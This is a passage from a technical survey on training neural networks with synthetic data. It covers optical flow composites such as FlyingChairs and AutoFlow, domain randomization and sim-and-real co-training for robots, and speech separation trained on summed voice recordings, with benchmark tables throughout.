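| Chairs, then Things | 3.79 | 14.18 | 4.05 |
| Things, then chairs | – | – | 4.60 |

Ilg and colleagues suggest that the chairs teach the network the general idea of matching colours before it can pick up confusing expectations about 3D motion and lighting. They describe this as avoiding shortcuts, but no experiment tested the explanation. Training on chairs first also helps less on natural inputs. On KITTI, chairs followed by Things clearly beat the mixture but beat chairs alone by only 0.1 pixels. This order still became standard.

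### Which properties of the training pictures matter

Mayer and colleagues made many versions of the chair data, changing one property at a time, and trained a network from scratch on each. Because they trained only one network per version, differences of a tenth of a pixel may be noise.

The first experiments replaced the chairs with random shapes cut out of photographs. Training on rectangles that only slid sideways or up and down gave an error of 5.29 on Sintel and 17.69 on KITTI. Using polygons and ellipses that also rotated and changed size reduced the errors to 4.52 and 15.48. Most of the improvement on KITTI came from the changes in size, presumably because everything ahead of a moving car appears to grow. The best version added thin shapes and bending, and reached 4.50 and 14.97. The chairs were not essential, since training on FlyingChairs itself gave higher errors of 4.67 and 16.23.

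The other properties were tested on Sintel Clean:

| Property | Versions | Endpoint error |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Flat colour cells / cloudy noise / photographs | 5.85 / 5.08 / 4.57 |
| Lighting | None / fixed shading / moving shadows and highlights | 4.41 / 4.16 / 4.22 |
| Size of motions | As in Sintel / doubled / tripled | 4.60 / 4.99 / 5.75 |
| Random changes during training | None / colour / geometry / both | 7.66 / 6.12 / 5.33 / 4.60 |

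Realistic lighting with physically correct shadows was no better than fixed shading, which gives plain surfaces some detail to match. Photographic textures helped a good deal, and random changes to colour and geometry helped most. Networks trained without these random changes did far worse, even with a new picture at every training step.

The group tested whether imitating camera flaws in training images helped with stereo matching, a related task in which a network finds how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures of a two-lens camera. Most cameras record one colour per pixel and fill in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which leaves coloured fringes. Adding such fringes to FlyingThings3D improved the score on KITTI by 5%. Imitating the blur of a cheap wide-angle lens gave visibly finer results on pictures from a camera with that lens, but the group had no true labels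 to measure the improvement.

Mayer and colleagues conclude that "realism is overrated". This is true of what the scenes show, but less true of textures, motions and cameras. Their driving data set used blocks for buildings and had no pedestrians, but its road layout and camera motion resembled KITTI's. Training on it gave an error of 11.09 on KITTI, compared with 16.23 for the chairs. On Sintel, it gave an error of 10.95, the worst of the five data sets they compared.

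### Searching for the best settings

Sun, Vlasic and colleagues (2021), in *AutoFlow*, let a search algorithm choose such properties. Their generator stacks flat layers, each with a photographic texture, a random polygon as its outline and a random motion, and then adds motion blur and fog. Its settings λ are the ranges from which it draws sizes, motions, blur and so on. The search looks for

λ* = argmin Ω(θ(λ))

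where θ(λ) is a network trained on pictures made with the settings λ, and Ω is its error on a target data set, usually Sintel Final. Each round trains eight networks with different settings, ranks them, and draws the next settings from nearer the best ones. Eight rounds took about a week on 48 graphics processors.

The network was RAFT, a 2020 design that refines its estimate over repeated steps.

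| RAFT's training data | Sintel Clean | Sintel Final | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 2.27 | 3.76 | 7.63 |
| Chairs, then Things | 1.68 | 2.80 | 5.92 |
| AutoFlow | 1.95 | 2.57 | 4.23 |

The search used Sintel's labels, so the KITTI column is the fairer test. Training on flat polygons gives a lower error there than training on rendered 3D objects, though the margin is probably smaller than it looks. Sun and colleagues used their own version of RAFT and warn that the comparison is not strictly fair. *Dense Flow from Adaptive Correspondence* (Hsieh and Yu, 2026) lists a KITTI error of 5.04 for RAFT trained on chairs and then Things, which would roughly halve AutoFlow's lead.

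A network trained on just four AutoFlow image pairs, randomly distorted during training, had an error of 3.57 on Sintel Final, lower than one trained on all 22,872 chair pairs. The network can hardly have learned much about what scenes contain from so few pictures.

The settings found by the search also conflict with Mayer and colleagues' conclusions about motion. AutoFlow's motions are mostly medium to large and don't resemble Sintel's. Sun and colleagues attribute this to tiny motions hardly affecting the average error, so the mismatch reflects a weakness of average error as a search target as well as a property of the data. Training on AutoFlow gave more accurate flow directions than training on chairs for every size of motion except those under one pixel.

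### Why an absurd scene can teach a real skill

Mayer and colleagues call optical flow a low-level, non-semantic task, since any two images with known correspondences make a valid example. An object detector can use surrounding water as evidence that something is a boat, but a flow network mostly has to find the patch in the second frame that looks like a given patch in the first. The geometry determines the correct match, whether the patch belongs to a van on a road or a chair above a mountain. In the error bound by Ben-David and colleagues, λ is therefore small, because the same matching rule works on composites and on natural video.

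In Sun and colleagues' experiments, replacing the polygons with the outlines of real objects changed the error on Sintel Final from 2.75 to 2.78, and taking the textures from Sintel itself did not help either. Seams can mislead a detector, but they did little harm here: using sharp edges instead of soft ones raised the error by 0.05 on Sintel Final and by 0.28 on KITTI. In both the composites and real video, an outline shows where the motion may change, but not its direction or distance.

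Training may not find a good matching rule even when one exists. Ilg and colleagues put a second network on top of a trained FlowNetS to correct its estimates, and trained the second one on chairs. The error on new chair pictures fell from 3.01 to 2.60, which would have looked like an improvement if they had tested only on chairs, but the error on Sintel rose from 3.79 to 4.29. They then shifted the second frame by the first network's estimate before passing it on, so that the second network had only the remaining motion to find. The errors fell to 1.94 on chairs and 2.93 on Sintel.

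Matching also can't determine every pixel's motion. As Hsieh and Yu point out, a pixel on a white wall matches many others, and a pixel that disappears behind something has no match. A network has to infer these motions from the surroundings, so it depends more on what it learned about how scenes move. Pixels that were hidden or had left the frame made up 14% of the labelled pixels on KITTI but 52% of the total error for WAFT, a 2025 model trained on chairs and Things.

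### Where the skill breaks down

Small motions were the first serious problem. In UCF101, a collection of real video clips of human actions, most pixels move less than one pixel between frames, far less than in Sintel or the chairs. Ilg and colleagues fed flow estimates to a program that recognises the actions. The program was right 79.9% of the time with flow from LDOF and 55.3% with flow from the original FlowNetS, although the two had similar errors on Sintel. The researchers made a new set of chairs with tiny motions and plain backgrounds, mixed it with FlyingThings3D, and added a network designed for small motions. The complete system, which also had other improvements, reached 79.5%. However, the new training data raised one network's error on KITTI 2015, where motions are large, from 8.94 to 10.07.

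Blur and weather change how a patch looks between frames or hide its detail. When Sun and colleagues removed motion blur from the AutoFlow pictures, the error rose from 2.75 to 3.77 on Sintel Final and from 4.66 to 5.68 on KITTI. It hardly changed on Sintel Clean, which has no blur. Removing fog had a smaller effect, raising the error on Sintel Final to 3.11. Removing the random colour changes that imitate changing light had the largest effect, tripling the error on KITTI to 14.06. A generator can imitate all of these effects, but only if its designers think to include them.

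Reijalt and colleagues looked for such failures in a wider range of real video. They tested models trained on chairs and Things on 8,204 pairs of real frames, including 1,000 that they labelled by hand at five points each. Across all models, those that scored better on KITTI and Sintel also tended to score better on the real frames. Among models that beat RAFT on the usual benchmarks, this pattern disappeared, and accuracy on real video stagnated or even fell. In pairs where nothing moves and only the light changes, a small version of SEA-RAFT, a faster successor to RAFT, predicted motion, while an older model with a similar KITTI score correctly predicted almost none. The models came from different teams with different training details, so the results don't show whether the composites or the newer designs caused these failures.

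### What the models of 2025 and 2026 train on

Researchers still use FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D. Hsieh and Yu trained their model, FATE, on them in that order and report an error of 3.11 on KITTI 2015. FlowNet 2.0 had an error of 10.10 and RAFT 5.04 after training on the same two sets, so most of a decade's progress on this benchmark came from better networks. But FATE builds on DINOv3, an image network already trained on ordinary photographs, so it does not learn from composites alone.

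Other flow models add more synthetic data. *MegaFlow* (2026), for example, also trains on TartanAir, which has over a million rendered pairs. Reijalt and colleagues found that larger synthetic sets did not necessarily improve accuracy on their hand-labelled frames. Flow-Anything (2025) instead learns from large numbers of single photographs. When Reijalt and colleagues ran it on KITTI, its error was 1.92, well below FATE's.

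Stereo matching has moved to much larger synthetic training sets. *FoundationStereo* (2025) introduced a set of one million image pairs, and *WAFT-Stereo* (2026) uses about 7.7 million pairs from a dozen sources. Trained without real stereo pairs, WAFT-Stereo made 81% fewer errors larger than one pixel than FoundationStereo did on ETH3D, a benchmark of real indoor and outdoor photographs. This comparison excludes points that only one camera can see.

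Researchers still disagree about how realistic synthetic training data should be. *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?* (2025) repeated the approach of Mayer and colleagues with a newer network and found that some realism helps, but that fully realistic scenes have too little variety of shape. *SimpleProc* (2026) reports that a small set of simple rules can generate effective training data for the related task of recovering depth from several views.

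Some developers now finish training on natural images without any human labels. *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) trains a small model on synthetic pairs and then on half a million real ones, using FoundationStereo's estimates as labels. *Fast-FoundationStereo* (2025) also adds real pairs labelled by a model. The small model learns from real images this way, but it also learns the labelling model's mistakes, so *Lite Any Stereo V2* filters out labels that look unreliable.

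How much this helps is less clear in point tracking, where a model follows chosen points through a video. Most trackers learn from Kubric, a generator of simple rendered scenes. *AllTracker* (2025) reports that labels made by models on real video bring only minor gains, and instead adds synthetic flow data in no special order. *Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), by contrast, supports using such labels. It trains a separate network to pick the most reliable of several trackers' estimates, then uses those choices to adapt a Kubric-trained tracker to 4,864 real videos. Shifting the weight gradually from synthetic to real videos worked slightly better than switching all at once.

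## Robot vision trained in simulators with randomized appearance

Mayer and colleagues found that random changes to colour and geometry helped flow networks more than realistic lighting did. Roboticists had their own reasons to try such changes. A robot can practise in a simulator without breaking anything, but Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) note in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that simulators leave out bending parts, play in the gears and wear, and that rendered pictures lack the richness and noise of real camera images. Roboticists call this domain gap the reality gap. They can narrow it by measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match, but this is slow and error-prone.

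Domain randomization makes the simulator more varied instead of more accurate. For each training picture, a program draws new textures, lights, camera positions and distractor objects from wide ranges, and assembles them into a scene that need not look real. If ξ stands for all these settings and p(ξ) for the distribution they come from, training looks for the network f_θ that minimises

E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} E_{(x, y) ~ S(ξ)} [ L(f_θ(x), y) ]

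Here S(ξ) is the simulator with settings ξ, x is a picture, y is its label, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. Suppose the network has to find a cube. If the simulated cube is always red, the network can get a low loss by looking for red. If the simulator picks a random colour for each picture, that rule fails in most pictures, and only shape and size work in all of them. Dwibedi and colleagues' varied blending applies the same idea to a single random setting, the type of edge.

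The real world doesn't appear in the formula, so the method relies on the hope that a network that works for nearly all ξ will also work on a real camera image.

### Finding a block on a table

Tobin and colleagues trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. The objects were eight plain shapes, such as a cone and a cube. The simulator covered every surface with a flat colour, a gradient or a checker pattern in random colours, and put up to ten distractors on the table. It also moved the camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around roughly the right position and turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

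On 480 real pictures, the average error across the eight shapes was 1.0 cm for an object alone on the table, 1.2 cm with distractors, and 1.6 cm when something partly hid the object. The error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so much of the accuracy did not transfer. Enough remained for grasping, and a robot using two of the most reliable networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

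The researchers then left out parts of the randomization and trained each version on 20,000 images. The table gives the average error in centimetres on real images.

| Training pictures | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomization | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

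A network trained without distractors did almost as well as the full version on an empty table, but its error was four times as large on a cluttered one. Randomizing the simulated camera helped even though the real camera never moved, probably because the simulated camera's position only approximately matched the real one's.

Accuracy also depended on the variety of textures. With 10,000 training pictures, it fell markedly when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, 1,000 pictures did about as well as 10,000. Given enough simulated pictures, the network did nearly as well without earlier training on real photographs, which Tobin and colleagues had expected it to need. This result is therefore a cleaner case of transfer than most of the detector experiments with pasted objects.

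### Random cars against a copy of the test streets

In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) tried the method on cars in KITTI's street photographs, a harder target than a coloured block on a table. Their program placed up to 14 cars, chosen from 36 models, at random in a scene, covered them with random photographic textures, added geometric shapes as distractors, and used a random photograph as the background. They compared 100,000 of these pictures, as training data, with Virtual KITTI, a set of about 2,500 rendered pictures made to match the KITTI streets as closely as possible.

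The randomized pictures gave higher average precision than Virtual KITTI for two of three detectors, 71.5 against 64.6 and 46.3 against 36.1. For Faster R-CNN, the best of the three, Virtual KITTI gave a slightly higher score, 79.7 against 78.1. The randomized set was 40 times as large, which may account for part of its advantage, although its scores stopped rising after about 10,000 pictures when the network had already trained on real photographs. In a separate test, keeping the light fixed lowered average precision by 6.1 points, leaving the random textures off the cars lowered it by 4.7, and removing the distractors lowered it by only about one.

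Real photographs still made a large difference. Faster R-CNN scored about 96.4 when trained on 6,000 real photographs alone, 98.5 when trained on the randomized pictures first, and about 96.9 when trained on Virtual KITTI first. Virtual KITTI gave better results than the randomized pictures when no real photographs were used, but the randomized pictures became the better starting point as the number of real photographs grew. Tremblay and colleagues suggest that real photographs supply the resemblance to KITTI that had been Virtual KITTI's advantage, while the variety of the randomized pictures remains useful.

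A detector trained on COCO, a separate dataset of natural photographs that includes cars, scored only 56.1 on KITTI. Further training on the randomized pictures raised its score to 83.7. However, when a detector trained on the randomized pictures had to find nearly all the cars, it made more false detections than one trained on Virtual KITTI. The researchers suspect that it lacked context, such as the way parked cars line up. Pictures of boats pasted into living rooms also lacked realistic context.

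### The Rubik's cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an ambitious early test in which networks trained only on simulated data controlled a five-fingered robot hand as it turned a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. One network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras, and another, the policy, chose the finger movements. The policy learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completed moves and a penalty for dropping the cube.

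Choosing the ranges by hand had taken the team months in an earlier project, so they automated it with a method they call automatic domain randomization. The program draws each setting, such as the size of the cube, uniformly between a lower and an upper limit. For the policy, both limits start at a value that fits the real robot. From time to time, the program fixes one setting at one of its limits and tests the network. It moves that limit outward if the average result is good enough and back inward if the result is too poor. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s².

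The vision network shows how little a score in simulation can reveal:

| Randomization | Orientation error in simulation | Orientation error on real images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0° | 128.8° |
| Ranges set by hand | 6.5° | 7.8° |
| Automatic ranges | 15.8° | 7.5° |

Random guessing gives an average error of about 127°, so the network with the lowest error in simulation had learned nothing usable about real images. Setting the randomization ranges automatically rather than by hand more than doubled the error in simulation, because the simulated images became harder, but it slightly reduced the error on real images.

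To test the whole system, the team had the hand scramble a solved cube with a fixed sequence of 43 moves, which is as hard as solving it. They ran ten trials per policy.

| Policy | How the system knew the face angles | Average moves completed | At least half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
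| Automatic, months, largest run | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate represents two successes in ten trials, using a cube with sensors that measured its face angles. With cameras alone, the hand never finished the sequence. The first two rows are a fair comparison because they used the same training time and computing power, but the gap between them is small. The largest run also used far more computation and changed the network several times, so its success cannot be attributed to the wider ranges alone.

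A simpler task, turning a plain block to a given orientation, gives stronger evidence for automatic ranges. After equally long training, the policy with hand-set ranges made 42.5 turns in a row in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while the policy with automatic ranges made 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand.

### Why a policy needs memory

A vision network trained on randomized textures can learn to ignore colour, because a cube's position doesn't depend on it. With randomized physics, the right finger movement does depend on the properties that vary, such as the cube's size and friction, so the policy has to infer them while handling the cube.

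Akkaya and colleagues gave their policy a memory, a set of internal values that it updates at every step. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the policy slowed down again and then recovered. They also trained a small network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial and later rose above 80%.

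In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analyze domain randomization mathematically. They model the simulator as a set of M possible worlds that share the same states and actions but differ in what each action does. They assume that the real world is one of them, but that nobody knows which. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward over all M worlds. They bound how much less total reward this policy would collect over H steps in the real world than the best policy for that world.

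A toy example shows the role of memory. Suppose a robot gets H tries at opening a door and earns one point each time it succeeds. The door opens by pushing in one world and by pulling in another, but looks the same in both. A policy without memory can always push, which earns nothing in the second world, or choose at random, which loses half the points on average in both. Either way, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to H. A policy with memory can try pushing once, remember the result, and lose at most one point.

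The proof generalises this. Suppose some policy with memory has a gap of at most C in every world. Its average gap is then also at most C, and the trained policy's average gap can't be larger, since training found the best average. No gap is negative, so even if the trained policy's entire loss falls in one world, its gap there is at most M·C. It remains to find a policy with a small C, and Chen and colleagues construct one that explores and learns as it acts. Their bound is

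gap = O( D √(M³ H log(MH)) )

where D limits how many steps it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, the total loss grows with √H, so making the task four times as long halves the loss per step. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in the effect of at least one action, the loss grows only logarithmically with H. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives a related result for linear controllers. For some collections of systems, no controller that uses only the current state can stabilise all of them, while one that also uses recent history can.

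The theory makes demanding assumptions: the real world is in the set, training finds the best policy, and the robot can recover from any state, which it can't do after dropping the cube. It also assumes the state is known, so it covers randomized physics but not recognising objects in randomized pictures.

### Ranges that are too wide, and factors left out

Settings such as friction vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible worlds. For this case, Chen and colleagues divide the main part of their bound by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world. That probability shrinks quickly as the number of settings grows. If 20 settings each have to fall within a particular tenth of their range, it is 1 in 10²⁰. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) concludes that the ranges have to be chosen carefully, with strong prior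 knowledge of the real world, which randomization was supposed to make unnecessary.

Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. If it can't estimate early on how slippery the cube is, it has to move in a way that suits the most slippery cubes as well, which makes it slower on an ordinary one. This loss follows from optimising an average. The theory gives only an upper limit on the loss, not its size on a real robot, so it is consistent with the cube experiments, where wider ranges went with better results on the real hand. The automatic method also widened a range only when the policy performed well enough, which made training easier. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed ranges from the start, wider ranges took longer to learn.

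Randomization doesn't protect against changes in a factor that nobody randomized, as the network trained without distractors showed. Akkaya and colleagues tried to allow for unknown effects by using untrained random networks to disturb the simulation. Their robot hand could still turn the cube several times while wearing a rubber glove or with some fingers tied together, though neither condition was in the training data. They didn't count successes and failures in these tests.

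### Simulated and real demonstrations together

Since 2025, several teams have trained robots on simulated and real data at the same time, a method called co-training. The robot learns to imitate demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a planning program steering it through a task. Training minimises α·L_sim + (1 − α)·L_real, where L_sim and L_real are the losses on simulated and real data and α is the share of simulated examples.

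Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested this on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, such as moving a cup or closing a cabinet door. Robots trained on only 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task had an average success rate of 45.3%. Adding thousands of simulated demonstrations raised it to 83.2%. The door task, which went from 10% to 100%, pulled up the average gain, but the other five tasks still gained 27 points on average. Adding simulated data not designed for the real tasks helped nearly as much, raising the success rate to 76.8%.

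The share of simulated data needed tuning. On the cup task, the success rate was 95% when 99% of the examples were simulated, but 60% when 99.9% were. Leaving the simulated camera unadjusted lowered success on the same task from 95% to 70%. Simulated data helped most visibly where the real demonstrations had gaps. Maddukuri and colleagues removed all real demonstrations with the cup in the middle of the table, then tested the robot with the cup there. Adding simulated data raised success from 43% to 100%.

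In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a single task, pushing a T-shaped block to a marked position. Adding simulated demonstrations improved the best policy from 2 successes in 20 to 14 when there were 10 real demonstrations, and from 10 to 19 when there were 50. With 150 real demonstrations, real data alone gave 20 out of 20. Adding more simulated data eventually stopped helping, and only more real data raised the maximum performance.

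Wei and colleagues found that good policies co-trained on simulated and real data distinguish between the two, whereas domain randomization aims to make the real world look like one more simulation. A simple classifier that read a policy's internal values could tell simulated from real input with 100% accuracy just after the image processing and 74 to 93% at the last layer. To check whether the policy uses the difference, the researchers replaced the real world with a second simulator, so that they could control how the two differed. When the physics differed, making the two simulators look identical lowered the success rate, and adding a label that named the simulator restored it. When the physics matched, making them look identical helped. The visual difference was therefore useful only as a sign of which physics applied.

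*HyperSim* (2026) describes co-training differently, as a way to make policies learn features that stay the same in simulation and reality. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026), Lei, Liu and colleagues found that both descriptions are partly right. A network that represents simulated and real scenes in completely different ways can't use what it learns in one in the other, but a network that represents them identically mixes up actions that suit different physics. In tests between two simulators, pushing the representations apart lowered average success from 52% to 47%. On two of three tasks, policies also did worse when only the physics differed than when the appearance differed as well.

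The paper's method labels each input to the network as simulated or real and trains the rest of the network's representation to be as similar as possible for both. On three real tasks, success was 28% with real data alone, 51% with ordinary co-training and 70% with the paper's method. The last two figures use the best of three mixing ratios for each task, chosen after the real-world tests. Averaged over all three ratios, they fall to 39% and 54%.

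## Speech separation trained on voices added together

Speech separation means turning a recording of two people talking at once into one track per voice, for instance so that a program can transcribe a meeting. The usual way to train a network for this requires the correct tracks. A recording of a robot demonstration includes the movements to imitate, but a recording of overlapping speech doesn't include the separate tracks, because the voices reached the microphone together. Headsets don't solve the problem, because each one also picks up the other speakers, as Sivaraman, Wisdom and colleagues (2021) note in *Adapting Speech Separation to Real-World Meetings Using Mixture Invariant Training*.

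Researchers therefore work backwards. They take two recordings of single speakers, s₁ and s₂, add them, and keep the originals as the correct answers:

x(t) = s₁(t) + s₂(t)

Adding voice recordings together is more physically realistic than pasting a chair onto a mountain in an image, because sound waves in air also add. The artificial mixtures differ from natural ones in what happens to each voice before the voices combine, and in when people speak.

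### What a sum leaves out

Luo, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CF-AVSS*, write a real recording as a different sum, here with two speakers:

y(t) = (h₁ ∗ s₁)(t) + (h₂ ∗ s₂)(t) + n(t)

The last term, n, is background noise. Each h is a room impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if a single click came from that speaker's position. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds a delayed and weakened copy of the voice for every echo. If the room had a single echo, arriving 0.05 seconds late at 40% of the original strength, the first term would be s₁(t) + 0.4·s₁(t − 0.05). Real rooms have many echoes, so the echoes of each word overlap the next word.

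A program can imitate echoes and noise, but the standard composites also differ from natural conversation in their timing. Both voices in these composites talk from beginning to end, while people in conversation mostly take turns. In *LibriMix*, Cosentino, Pariente and colleagues (2020) put the typical overlap in meetings and dinner parties at 20% or less. People also react to each other by waiting, interrupting or murmuring agreement, but the composites combine recordings of strangers reading from different books, so the voices don't respond to each other.

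### How a separator is trained and scored

The usual score is the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, or SI-SDR, which some papers call SI-SNR. If s is the true voice and ŝ is the network's track,

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖αs‖² / ‖ŝ − αs‖² ), with α = ⟨ŝ, s⟩ / ‖s‖²

Here αs is the part of the track that matches the true voice, and everything else counts as error. The factor α makes the score independent of volume. Suppose two equally loud, uncorrelated voices overlap. The untouched mixture scores 0 decibels (dB) for either voice, because the other voice is an error of equal energy. If the network reduces the other voice to a tenth of its amplitude, the error has a hundredth of the energy and the score is 20 dB. Many papers report the improvement over the untouched mixture.

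The network also has to return its tracks in some order, and the order in which the researchers listed the voices is arbitrary. Permutation-invariant training removes this problem by minimising

L = min over π of Σᵢ ℓ(sᵢ, ŝ_π(i))

where ℓ is the loss for one track, often the negative SI-SDR, and π is a way of pairing tracks with voices. With two voices there are two pairings. The program computes the loss for both and trains on the smaller one, so a network that separates the voices perfectly but swaps them gets no penalty.

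Both formulas need the true voices, so researchers can't use either one directly on a natural recording. For a long time, the field therefore tested its networks on composites as well.

### Near-perfect scores and real rooms

The standard benchmark, WSJ0-2mix, is made from sentences people read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal* into a close microphone. A program picks sentences from two speakers, makes one up to 5 dB louder than the other, and adds the recordings together. The training set has 20,000 mixtures, or 30 hours, from about 100 speakers. By 2020, the best networks separated these mixtures so well that Cosentino and colleagues called the results almost indistinguishable from the original voices.

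They then trained one network design, Conv-TasNet, on WSJ0-2mix and on their own LibriMix, which adds voices from audiobooks. On LibriMix test mixtures, the network trained on WSJ0-2mix scored about 4 dB lower than the one trained on LibriMix. On WSJ0-2mix test mixtures, the LibriMix network scored only 0.8 dB lower than the WSJ0-2mix one. On a third set, which neither network had trained on, the WSJ0-2mix network was again 3 to 4 dB behind. Differences in the recordings that were added together can explain the gap. LibriMix has 212 hours of training mixtures from about 900 speakers, recorded in many different rooms, and its vocabulary is twelve times as large as that of WSJ0-2mix. Missing echoes or turn-taking can't explain the gap, because none of the test sets has echoes and both voices talk throughout in all of them.

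Cosentino and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which networks trained on full overlap did poorly on sparse overlap. Their own test shows a milder problem. They compared Conv-TasNet with an ideal mask, a filter computed from the true voices. With full overlap, the network improved the mixture by 15.3 dB and the mask improved it by 13.8 dB. With 20% overlap, the figures were 20.0 and 19.6, and with none they were 31.9 and 43.7. The network's scores rose as the task became easier, but its lead over the mask shrank and then became a deficit of 11.8 dB.

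To test separators on real mixtures instead of composites, Subakan, Ravanelli and colleagues (2021), in *REAL-M*, asked pairs of people in the same room to read different sentences aloud at the same time. They collected 1,436 recordings, made on laptops and phones in many different places. The voices were never recorded separately, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the separation score, SI-SDR, from the mixture and the separated tracks alone. They trained it on composites, for which they could compute the true SI-SDR of every track. The tracks came from nine separators (three designs, each at three stages of training), so that the training data included bad tracks as well as good ones.

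The estimated scores correlated with the true scores at 0.82 to 0.87 on new composites. Five people also rated the separation of 50 real recorded mixtures, and the average estimate rose with their ratings.

The best networks reach about 20 dB on WSJ0-2mix. On WHAMR!, a version with added noise and simulated echoes, Subakan and colleagues report about 8 dB. On the real recordings, the estimate for a strong network trained on WHAMR! was 2.9 dB. This figure is rough because the estimator was also trained on composites and can only return values between 0 and 10. In a check that didn't use this estimator, the better of two speech recognisers had a word error rate of 60.7% on the separated tracks, although some of those errors surely came from the recogniser itself.

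### Simulating more of the room and the conversation

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization of Speech Separation in Real-World Scenarios*, tried to add the missing properties to the composites. Their program draws on 6,149 hours of speech, mostly podcasts, and, like domain randomization, varies as much as it can. Its acoustic part changes the speed, volume, echoes and tone of each voice. Its content part randomly includes or omits a second speaker, a steady noise or a sound such as a barking dog, and cuts the speech into pieces with silences between them.

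The researchers trained the same network with each part switched on or off. The table gives the SI-SDR improvement in decibels. The first two test sets come from their own simulator, and the third is Libri2Mix, the two-speaker version of LibriMix.

| Training mixtures | Steady noise only | Noise, sound events and echoes | Libri2Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sums | 9.9 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Acoustics varied | 14.8 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
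| Content varied | 18.9 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Both varied | 20.1 | 13.1 | 11.5 |

Varying the content did not improve results on mixtures with echoes unless the acoustics varied too, in which case it added 6 dB. The first two columns give the full simulation an advantage because it also generated the test mixtures. But the gain on Libri2Mix shows that the benefit extends to mixtures the team's own simulator did not make.

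Listeners rated the separation of 16 real recordings from 1 to 5. The unprocessed recordings got 2.20. A network trained on WHAMR! got 1.96, so listeners preferred no separation, although it had the best rating on WHAMR! itself. Replacing its training speech with the larger collection raised the rating to 2.53, the full simulation raised it to 2.75, and additional training losses raised it to 3.03. More varied voices therefore helped more than the simulation did. However, 16 recordings is a small sample, and the error margins are narrow only because each recording was rated many times.

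The additional losses mattered mostly for tracks that should be silent. When only one person speaks, the second track should be empty, but SI-SDR is undefined for an empty track, so training on SI-SDR alone does little to keep that track quiet.

### Learning from real meetings without the answers

Mixture invariant training avoids the need for separate voices. Sivaraman and colleagues used it on the AMI corpus, a collection of recorded meetings, as follows:

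1. Take two unlabelled recordings, x₁ and x₂, each with any number of voices.
2. Add them and give the sum to the network, which returns M tracks.
3. List every way of assigning each track to one of the two recordings. With four tracks there are 2⁴ = 16 ways.
4. For each assignment, add up the tracks given to each recording and compare the two totals with x₁ and x₂.
5. Train on the assignment with the smallest error.

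In symbols, with ŝ as the stack of tracks and A as a 2 × M table of zeros and ones that records the assignment, the loss is

L = min over A of Σₙ ℓ(xₙ, [Aŝ]ₙ)

Suppose Ann and Ben talk in the first recording and Carla talks in the second. If the network leaves Ann and Carla on one track, no assignment of tracks to recordings can rebuild both recordings, so the loss is high. Leaving Ann and Ben on one track would not raise the loss, but as long as the network can't detect which voices were recorded together, separating all three is the safe solution.

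That condition can fail, as it did with the AMI meetings, which took place at three sites. When the researchers added together recordings from different sites, the network separated voices poorly because it used the location as a cue. It could presumably sort voices by the sound of the room and leave those from the same room together. The researchers removed this shortcut, which was created by the way the mixtures were made, by adding together only recordings from the same site.

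Listeners rated the networks' output on 92 real stretches of overlapping speech from 0 to 100. The SI-SDR scores come from composites built from the meeting recordings. The networks in this table differ only in their training data.

| Training data | Improvement on meeting composites (dB) | Listeners' rating of real meetings |
|---|---|---|
| None (unprocessed sound) | 0 | 38.0 |
| Added audiobook voices with simulated echoes | −0.1 | not tested |
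| Unlabelled meetings, 71 hours | 3.9 | 40.5 |
| Unlabelled everyday sound, 5,800 hours | 4.0 | 42.5 |
| Audiobook voices and meetings | 4.2 | 41.9 |
| Everyday sound first, then both | 4.9 | 43.9 |

The ratings have a margin of error of 2 points. All the trained networks in the last column beat the unprocessed sound, but most differences between them are too small to be meaningful. Training on everyday sound alone did nearly as well as the full combination, so the benefit of adapting to meetings is clearer on the composites than on the real recordings.

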